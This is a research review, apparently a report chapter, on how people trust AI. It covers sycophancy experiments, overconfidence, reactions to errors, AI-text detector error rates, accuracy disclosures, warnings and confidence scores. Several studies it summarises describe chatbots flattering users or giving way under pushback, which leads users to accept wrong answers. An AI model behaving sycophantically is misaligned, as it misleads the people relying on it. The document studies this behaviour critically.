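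*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's tone. The 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. Only seven participants mentioned its warmth when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

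Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, and to flatter them where criticism would be more useful, sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and tested whether it kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly challenged it. The model was right 81.9 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent when told to agree with users. People who then talked to these versions rated the accurate one as less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and as less respectful and satisfying than all the others. But they discussed policy questions and got feedback on emails, rather than working through the test questions, so they had no chance to see that it was more accurate.

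More flattery doesn't always increase trust. Naveed and Fain found no significant gain in trust from making the ordinary model more flattering. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust rose as responses went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy combined with high friendliness lowered trust, because users found it insincere or manipulative. Mild agreement may therefore cause more overtrust than gushing praise, because people don't notice it.

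People can also like a flattering assistant without thinking its advice is good. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Most of those who could choose a response style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

Agreement does a different kind of harm when people mistake it for evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how even a perfectly rational person could be misled this way. Suppose someone is trying to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers. The true rule is "any rising numbers", but she guesses "even numbers that go up by two". A sycophantic AI offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit her guess, so she grows more certain, but neither could have shown her that it was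 too narrow, as 3, 7, 40 would have. The same could happen if the teacher asks the essay grader, "Isn't this really a B?" and counts its agreement as a second opinion, even though it tells her almost nothing.

### Overrating one's own judgement

Without an outside check, people rely on their own sense of whether an answer is right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, although the questions were unusually tricky. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately in those subjects, but they were no better at resisting the chatbot. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard resisted it more.

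Yazan and colleagues found that feeling familiar with a topic could also mislead people. Participants who said they knew a topic agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers about it, and got fewer of those questions right. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, the chatbot named Venezuela instead of Colombia as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil. A person who half remembers something about Venezuelan forests may take that memory as confirmation of the answer.

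Overconfidence in their own answers can also make people trust an AI too little. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then decided on a final answer. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it while the other was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. The most skilled teams were especially prone to this, which Gor and colleagues attributed to overconfidence in their first answers.

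People's own confidence is still some guide, however. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that the chatbot would persuade 82 per cent of people who were right but only 50 per cent sure, and 60 per cent of those who were right and 90 per cent sure. Among people who were wrong, greater confidence made much less difference. People who are confident and right may know something that helps them see through a bad argument. A teacher who has taught a novel for ten years probably has such knowledge when she reads essays on it, but she is at risk of being misled if she feels equally sure about an essay on a book she has only skimmed.

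### Reactions to a visible error

A teacher who finds that an AI system gave a D to the best essay in the class is likely to lose more confidence in it than she would in a colleague who made the same mistake, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The paper reports five studies in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the algorithm's or a person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm at work had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a less accurate human, even if they had seen it beat the human.

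*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants estimated quantities from images and forecast how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other.

Both results can be true because they concern different moments. Logg and colleagues varied where people thought advice came from, which shows how much people trust algorithms based on reputation. Dietvorst and colleagues examined what happens after people see an algorithm perform, including its mistakes. Someone can start out trusting an algorithm more than a person and then lose that trust faster. Jones and colleagues' results fit this account, since people relied heavily on the AI at first and relied on it less when they learned of its errors.

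Other explanations concern who is deciding and what they are deciding about:

- **The alternative to the algorithm.** In Logg and colleagues' work, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's.
- **Expertise.** Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also notes that aversion is often stronger among experts.
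- **The task.** *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites research by Castelo and others in which reactions depended on whether the task seemed objective or subjective. This can't explain everything, since Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms even in forecasts of romantic attraction.
- **Who bears the result.** Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of Logg's paper, passes on a suggestion that people favour algorithms when deciding for others and avoid them when deciding for themselves. It presents this as a question for future research.

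These divisions give mixed predictions for the essay grader. A teacher is an expert with her own opinion of each essay, and marking seems partly subjective, which should make her sceptical. But she is deciding about other people, and she may never see the system's errors, which should make her less sceptical. She can also change any grade, which should reduce her aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

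A newer experiment suggests that reactions to errors can also be too weak. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The bidding rules made it best to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

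More errors therefore meant less use, but bids fell by less than the tool's record justified. If people had multiplied the reward by the success rate they had seen, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a fall of 20 cents. Their actual bids fell by 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill, but by this measure they undervalued the best version of the tool the most.

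Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on the simplest diagrams to put people off more than errors on the most complex ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems harder to predict. The bids barely differed, at $0.23 and $0.25, and the gap could be chance. Participants' general expectations of AI did drop slightly more after errors on easy tasks, but this didn't clearly affect what they would pay. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

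### The same trust can help or hurt

Whether trust in an AI helps someone depends on whether its answer is right. Yazan and colleagues measured participants' general trust in chatbots and compared it with their scores on six questions. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times as high when it was wrong. Over all six questions, trust made no detectable difference because the gains and losses cancelled out.

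The gains and losses from trusting the chatbot cancelled out because the researchers had made it wrong half the time. If it had been right nine times in ten, the trusting participants would probably have done better than the others, although they would still have accepted more of its mistakes. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected the ratings.

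Participants could check the chatbot's answers using a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions and less likely to look elsewhere. Whether participants checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the question, and whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect.

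Opening more web pages also didn't lead to better answers. Yazan and colleagues think people started from the chatbot's answer and stopped once they found one page that agreed with it. The researchers had also chosen questions on which web sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools did better on average, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What people do in real conversations

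In experiments, researchers arrange the chatbot's errors. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied how people respond to AI answers in ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, each consisting of an AI answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of these cases, for example by asking for a source or pointing out an error, and carried on in the rest.

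The answers gave users little to check against. Of the 368,644 answers, 31.9 per cent appeared to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33 per cent contained a web address. In a small audit, only about two-thirds of the apparent appeals to authority were genuine, which would lower that share to about 21 per cent. The share with web addresses may be too low, because the published records may have lost links that users saw on screen.

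The records aren't enough to establish that the other 71.3 per cent reflects overtrust, because they don't include what people did outside the conversation. A user who checked the answer in another tab, found it correct and moved on to the next question looks the same as one who believed it without a thought. Biswas and Lin also left out answers that got no reply, so a user who spotted a mistake and closed the window isn't counted. The program that sorted the replies may have missed some checks too, and nobody measured how many.

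Biswas and Lin didn't measure whether the answers were right, so even a perfect record of checking wouldn't show whether accepting an answer was a mistake. Users who challenged only wrong answers and users who challenged answers at random could both produce the 28.7 per cent figure.

The logs show that checking is uneven. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged at least 70 per cent of the time. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing. Feedback may again be the reason, because users can tell at once that an answer is wrong if its code doesn't run, but a weak paragraph gives no such signal. The difference could equally reflect the users or the quality of the answers. The pattern resembles the split between habitual checkers and non-checkers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment,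 though participants there all faced the same set of questions.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance on an AI's answer from two earlier steps, scepticism (suspecting that the answer may be wrong) and verification (checking it). Nearly every study in their review measured reliance, but few measured the other two directly. If a teacher keeps an AI's wrong grade, measuring reliance alone doesn't show whether she never suspected it, suspected it but lacked time to check, or checked it and missed the error.

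### When undertrust costs more

As systems improve, unnecessary distrust becomes more expensive. Suppose the teacher and the essay grader disagree on 20 pass-or-fail verdicts, and each is right on 10. She loses 10 correct verdicts if she always overrules the system and 10 if she always gives way. Then the supplier improves the model, and the system is right on 17 of the 20. Always giving way now costs her 3 correct verdicts, while always overruling it costs 17. If she formed her opinion on the old version, she may not notice the change, because she learns little from the correct grades she rejects. (The sum treats all errors as equally costly.)

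Opinions of AI can go out of date quickly. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that chatbots were known to get wrong, but current models could answer most of them, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves. Their participants also underestimated the chatbot. The harder they thought a question was for it, the more often they rejected its answer, including when it was right. This helped them avoid its wrong answers but slightly lowered their scores across all the questions, even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

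Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament offers more direct evidence. Teams missed correct help from their AI partners in 3.9 per cent of cases and let the AI replace a right answer with a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. Both figures are small and the players were experts, so people who know less could make the two errors in different proportions. The AI partners were also only 30 to 80 per cent accurate, and the teams would have lost more by ignoring a stronger one.

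The tournament also tested trust by letting teams silence an AI partner on questions where it could answer without asking them. Overtrust was more common here. In 73 per cent of these decisions, the team acted too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Silencing a partner too early was rarer but further from the best moment, by almost ten questions out of twenty on average. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by silencing their partners than they would have by leaving them on. The other, a strong team, silenced its partners too readily and lost points they could have won.

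## Telling users how often the system is wrong

People who use an AI system seldom find out how often it is wrong, but its supplier can test it and tell them. The simplest disclosure is a single error rate, such as "the system gets 20 per cent of grades wrong". That figure is useful only if it holds for the user's own cases and changes what the user does. Detectors of AI-written text show how poorly an error rate can match those cases. Their makers advertise very low error rates, and schools and universities use them to look for cheating, where a mistake can lead to a false accusation.

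### What an error rate leaves open

Suppose the school's essay grader comes with a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the essays that pupils wrote themselves. The table shows the results when teachers run 1,000 essays through it, depending on how many are AI-written.

| | 2% AI-written | 20% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays caught | 16 of 20 | 160 of 200 |
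| Pupils' own essays wrongly flagged | about 10 of 980 | 8 of 800 |
| All flagged essays | about 26 | 168 |
| Share of flagged essays that are innocent | about 38% | about 5% |
| Overall error rate | about 1.4% | 4.8% |

If 2 per cent of the essays are AI-written, about 10 of the 26 flagged essays were written by people. If 20 per cent are AI-written, only 8 of the 168 flagged essays were written by people, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

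Readers can easily confuse the chance that the detector flags an innocent essay, which is 1 per cent, with the chance that a flagged essay is innocent, which can be 38 per cent. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, a post by the maker of a widely used detector, combines a false positive rate below 1 per cent with the assurance that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is", but the low rate alone doesn't justify that assurance.

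The overall error rate is even less helpful, because it is lower when only 2 per cent of essays are AI-written, which is when the flags are least reliable. A detector that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be wrong about only 2 per cent of those essays.

Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that its staff avoid detectors, cites a similar calculation by Bassett and colleagues. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a catch rate of 90 per cent, the chance that a flagged paper is AI-written can be below 50 per cent or above 95 per cent. The first figure applies when about one paper in a hundred is AI-written, and the second when more than about 17 in a hundred are. The advisory adds that an institution cannot measure this share. That seems too pessimistic, because a school that trusts the detector's two rates can work backwards from the share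 of essays it flags:

share AI-written = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

If the school's detector flags 168 essays in 1,000, the estimated share of AI-written essays is (0.168 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or 20 per cent. When there is little cheating, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate substantially. With 26 flags, the estimate is 2 per cent. But if the true false positive rate were 2 per cent instead of 1, the same 26 flags would mean that fewer than 1 per cent of the essays were AI-written and that about three-quarters of the flagged ones were not.

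In some settings the share is above 20 per cent. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the commercial detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It classed 29 per cent of the essays from 2025 as AI-written, although the applicants had signed a statement that they had not used AI. If 29 per cent of essays were AI-written, about 3 in 100 flags from the school's detector would be false.

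A detector's rate of false flags depends on whether it is measured per document, per sentence or per person. Isley and colleagues also checked GPTZero on essays from 2020 to 2022, which applicants almost certainly wrote without ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of essays, depending on the year, but 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of applicants, because each applicant submitted at least five essays. In a school, if a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of essays, a pupil who writes 20 a year has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. If the detector instead reacts to a pupil's style, it will flag fewer innocent pupils but flag the same ones repeatedly. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, gives a rate of under 1 per cent for documents, counting only those in which the detector marks at least a fifth of the text, and about 4 per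 cent for sentences.

**Who is wrongly flagged.** Suppose that 100 of the 980 innocent essays are by pupils who learned English late, and that 6 of the 10 false flags are on their essays. Their false positive rate is 6 per cent and everyone else's is below half a per cent, but the supplier's figure is still 1 per cent. Mount Royal University cites a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3 per cent of these essays, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. Isley and colleagues tested a much newer detector and found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English language test, more often than others. People applying for a master's degree probably write better English than many schoolchildren still learning it, so the school would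 need to test the detector on its own pupils' essays.

Workado advertised its detector as 98 per cent accurate, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) records that the claim covered all types of text. A complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, alleged that independent testing found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose text and that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The FTC has since barred the company from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. These findings don't establish how accurate the detector is on school essays, which are closer to what Workado allegedly trained it on.

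### Detectors in independent tests

Turnitin's figure comes from its own data. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that the company had confirmed a false positive rate below 1 per cent on 800,000 papers written before GPT models. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues note in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) that GPTZero and a rival, Pangram, also advertise rates below 1 per cent.

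Several outside teams have tested commercial detectors on text that people certainly or almost certainly wrote themselves. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. Karr and colleagues used abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used a sample from a public benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI collected blog posts, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors and tested the detector versions available in June 2026. The table gives the share of human-written texts that each detector wrongly flagged. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest across genres or years.

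| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages, six genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 benchmark texts | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

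On text with no AI in it, the tests mostly support the error rates that Pangram and GPTZero advertise. But a detector that makes no errors on *n* texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1.5 per cent for 200 texts and 0.6 per cent for 495. None of these tests included Turnitin.

The rates also depend on settings. A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas used the test passages themselves to choose the threshold that best separated human from AI text for each detector and genre, so that every detector would perform at its best. A school can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which essays are AI-written. Even with thresholds chosen this way, RoBERTa, a free open-source detector, wrongly flagged 31 to 78 per cent of human text. Pangram and GPTZero can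 also label a text "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as a flag, Pangram's false positives on the older essays rose to between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent, and it would have flagged 12 per cent of applicants in 2022. A teacher who treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating therefore can't rely on the advertised rate.

Detectors' catch rates vary much more than their false positive rates. Epoch AI had three leading AI models write 297 passages from simple prompts, and Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most two. The models then wrote another 297 passages imitating real authors, with five samples of the author's work for each. Pangram missed 30 of these, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53, and all three did worst on scientific writing. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade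 detection, and both Pangram and GPTZero then caught fewer than 4 per cent. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram withstood a different humaniser, so the result depends on the humaniser and perhaps on the version of the detector.

When some pupils evade the detector, a flag also becomes weaker evidence against everyone else. Suppose 20 per cent of the school's essays are AI-written and every cheat uses a humaniser that cuts the catch rate to 4 per cent. The detector catches 8 of the 200 AI-written essays and still flags 8 of the 800 honest ones. Half of the flagged pupils are innocent, even though the false positive rate hasn't changed.

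People also disagree about what counts as an error. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of existing abstracts and make it sound more human. Pangram then flagged 64 per cent of the older abstracts and 80 per cent of the more recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. Those flags would be false accusations at a school that lets pupils polish their writing with AI, but correct at one that forbids it. Karr and colleagues describe the edits as a stand-in for permitted help, but their instructions allowed much more than correcting grammar.

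They also found that Pangram flagged 15 per cent of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 2 per cent in chemistry and 27 per cent in theology. Nobody knows how many of these authors used AI, so the figures aren't false positive rates. Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so it's unlikely that it simply misclassifies theologians' writing as AI-generated, although Karr and colleagues suggest that detectors react to the long, academic words common in the humanities. Theologians may be using more AI than chemists, or their style may have changed.

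Criticism of detectors can go out of date, as praise can. Mount Royal University's advisory is from August 2026, but many of the tests it cites are from 2023 and 2024, including one in which seven detectors averaged 39.5 per cent accuracy. Its stronger argument is that a teacher can't check a detector's score against anything, whereas she can compare a passage with the website a plagiarism program matched it to. According to the advisory, a third of Washington State University's misconduct cases over alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 were dismissed because a detector's verdict was the only evidence. A better detector would not have solved that problem, since the review board would still have had nothing else to examine.

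### How people respond to a stated accuracy

A relevant, honest accuracy figure is useful only if it influences what people do. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this by asking online workers to spot fake hotel reviews. There were 80 workers in each group, and each worker judged 20 reviews, with a bonus for every right answer. Those without help got 51.1 per cent right, about the same as guessing. Those who saw a program's verdict got 61.9 per cent right, and those who were also told that the program was about 87 per cent accurate got 74.6 per cent. Stating the program's true accuracy helped, but these workers would have scored about 87 per cent by accepting every verdict.

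Lai and Tan next gave other groups the same verdicts with false accuracy figures of 70, 60 or 50 per cent. People followed the program a little less as the figure fell. Yet even people told it was 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss, followed it more than people given no figure. It is odd that such a poor record should make anyone follow the program more, although people who are guessing anyway lose no accuracy by following a coin toss.

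When the statement added that the program was "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10 per cent less, which was roughly as often as when they saw no accuracy figure. Lai and Tan tried this wording only with stated accuracies of 50 and 60 per cent, so they didn't test whether it would help people appreciate a good system.

They also found that people followed the program more when it highlighted random words in the review. People accepted 73.4 per cent of its verdicts with random highlighting, and 78.7 per cent when it highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. Some of the effect of an accuracy figure may likewise come from adding a technical-looking detail to the screen, whatever the number is.

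People also form their own view of a system as they use it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both the system's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what people had observed. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) summarise the results in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. Participants predicted whether people at a dating event wanted to see their partner again. With no stated accuracy, their final answers agreed with the system's about 75 per cent of the time. Stated figures of 60 and 70 per cent didn't change this, and figures of 90 and 95 per cent raised it only to about 80 per cent. Once participants learned halfway through how accurate the system had been on their own cases, the stated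 figure no longer had an effect.

A published error rate should therefore matter most when people get no feedback, as with the teacher who never sees the correct grades. Even when she does get feedback, it isn't always a better guide than the published rate. If she re-marks ten essays marked by a grader that is right 80 per cent of the time, there is about an 11 per cent chance that she will find no errors. She would be wrong to set aside a supplier's test on a thousand similar essays because of those ten.

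Perhaps people respond weakly to accuracy figures because they don't fully understand percentages. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided on loan applications with a system that was 75 per cent accurate. Some participants read analogies that compared the system's accuracy with something familiar. The researchers concluded that familiar analogies can make the figure easier to understand, but people who read them didn't rely on the system more appropriately. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several topics, gave the same result. Participants' skill with numbers made no significant difference either.

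An analogy can change people's opinions without informing them. In research by Barilli and others, cited by He and colleagues, people rated risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900. Comparing the risks to drawing a red ball from a jar lowered both ratings by one point on a seven-point scale, so people were no better at telling the larger risk from the smaller.

He et al. suspect that their participants relied on the system too little because they overrated their own skill at judging loans. They didn't establish this, but it would explain why a clearer figure made no difference. To decide whose answer to accept, people need to know their own error rate as well as the system's. For example, Isley et al. asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which the detector GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays that officers thought more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero had classed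 32 per cent as human. GPTZero's verdicts are probably close to the truth because its false positive rate is low. A teacher who rejects a detector because it makes mistakes, and trusts her own suspicions instead, may falsely accuse more pupils.

Later research has moved from reporting overall accuracy towards describing where a system fails. Blanchard and colleagues single out a 2023 study in which Cabrera and others told people what kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. In three tasks, these descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that people can lose more by following an AI on the wrong cases than by following it too often overall.

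### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," but no error rate. For the warning to improve decisions, users must notice it, become more sceptical, and then check the AI's answers or follow them less. They must also do this mainly when the AI is wrong, or they will lose good advice along with the bad.

Little direct evidence shows whether users notice these warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a survey of 52 people who rated short paragraphs about medicine, finance or AI. Each paragraph had a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had none. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, people gave average ratings between 3.12 and 3.40 out of 5, and its position made no significant difference. Todkar suggests that people have learned to ignore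 such notices. However, the 3.12 came from paragraphs with no disclaimer. Since people reported being influenced by a disclaimer they had not seen, the ratings can't show whether anyone noticed the real ones.

Warnings can make people more sceptical. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and others in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it. That message was stronger than the usual disclaimer under a chatbot's answer, which may sometimes raise trust instead. Some of Todkar's respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limits and increased their confidence. This reaction is plausible, but the evidence is a few written comments, and nobody has measured how common it is.

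Scepticism doesn't reliably change what people do with an AI's answer. Spearing and colleagues' message didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims by the AI. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the standard chatbot warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in three ambiguous cases, then read what they believed was ChatGPT's argument for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.3 per cent of the time without the warning and 15.9 per cent with it.

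That paper's title is stronger than its evidence, which is compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. These students also gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people in earlier research gave to advice in general, so, as Kıyak and colleagues recognise, there was little overtrust for a warning to correct. The result is weaker evidence about people who believe most of what a chatbot tells them, such as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

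In another experiment, a warning did change behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues report that Bo and others (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions and on estimating quantities from images. They tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer, and each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But people generally did not become better at choosing when to follow the AI, and in some conditions they grew more confident after making poor choices.

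That is about the most one could expect from a general warning, because it is identical on every answer and nobody can use it to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It can improve discrimination only by prompting people to check, and a teacher deciding whether an essay is worth five minutes of checking needs to know how often the system is wrong about similar essays. A general warning is accurate and takes almost no effort to display, so there is no strong reason to remove it, but a supplier that displays one still hasn't told users how reliable the system is. Blanchard and colleagues add that the same organisation often advertises the system as dependable, which may cancel out any caution the warning produces.

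### Counts, by task and by kind of error

The evidence favours disclosing error rates as counts, with separate figures for each task and each kind of error. Lai and Tan's "5 out of 10" gives some support for counts. Cabrera and colleagues' experiments support describing where a system fails. The detector calculations show why false flags and missed cases need separate figures.

Epoch AI's results for detectors are a good model. They list Originality.ai's false positives as 2 of 165 blog passages, 1 of 165 scientific passages and 16 of 165 passages of fiction. An English teacher who sets short stories could not tell from the overall rate of 4 per cent that the detector wrongly flagged about one piece of fiction in ten. The results also give the length of the passages, as well as the version of each detector and the month of the test, which matter because a supplier can change a system without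 notice. Some suppliers publish similar breakdowns. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) gives Pangram's false positive rates for many kinds of writing.

For the essay grader that gets 80 of 100 grades right, a disclosure of this sort might look like this:

| Kind of essay | Checked by experienced markers | Right grade | Grade too high | Grade too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 60 | 57 | 2 | 1 |
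| Scanned handwriting | 40 | 23 | 4 | 13 |

The supplier could add a sentence such as: "Of every 10 handwritten essays, about 4 get the wrong grade, and most of those grades are too low." A teacher could then reread the handwritten essays, starting with those that got low grades. The counts also show how small the test was. With 17 errors in 40 handwritten essays, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 58 per cent, and a reader given only "42.5 per cent" would not see that uncertainty. A row showing how often experienced markers disagree with each other on the same essays would let the teacher compare the system with them.

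Researchers have tested parts of this format separately, mostly on people recruited online rather than on teachers, so we can only infer that the whole format helps. The teacher also can't use it to identify which grades on the handwritten essays are wrong. To find them without rereading all 40 essays, she would need some indication of the system's confidence in each grade.

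## Telling users how sure the system is of each answer

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. If the essay grader gave one essay a B with 95 per cent confidence and another a B with 55 per cent, the teacher would know to reread the second essay first, provided that grades given with higher confidence are right more often.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as pass and fail. Most classifiers compute a probability for each category and choose the most likely one, and its probability serves as the confidence score. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, built four classifiers to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Three produced probabilities directly, and a standard formula converted the fourth's output into one. Over 40 cases, the correlation between confidence and being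 right was 0.64 for one classifier and only 0.18 for another.

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". They can also ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. If a model grades an essay ten times and gives it a B eight times, the confidence score for the B is 80 per cent. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time would score 100 per cent.

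The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence. This is often the only practical choice because companies often restrict access to token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). But stated confidence usually falls between 80 and 100 per cent, according to earlier research cited by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* It also depends on the prompt. Models reported less confidence when told to answer as a layman than as an expert, although their accuracy was similar.

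Xu and colleagues compared several methods of estimating a model's confidence on the same questions. On expert-level physics, Llama 3 70B got a little over a third of the answers right. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 47 percentage points on average. The gap was 56 points for a method using three repeated answers and 26 for token probability. It was smallest, at 17 points, when the model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them. But that estimate covers the whole batch, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt.

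### What makes 80 per cent accurate

A confidence of 80 per cent is accurate if 80 per cent of all the answers with that score are right. A single wrong grade doesn't disprove it, since one in five should be wrong. To check the scores, researchers sort answers into bands of similar confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

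expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between confidence and accuracy)

Scores can pass this test without helping users decide which answers to check. If the school's grader, which is right 80 per cent of the time, attached "80 per cent" to every grade, its calibration error would be zero, but the teacher wouldn't know which grades to check. If it instead attached 95 per cent to typed essays and 57.5 per cent to handwritten ones, matching its accuracy on each kind, the error would still be zero, and she would know to concentrate on the handwritten essays.

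A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The grader that gives every answer the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and the one that separates typed from handwritten essays has an AUC of 0.78.

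### The gap between a model's confidence and its users'

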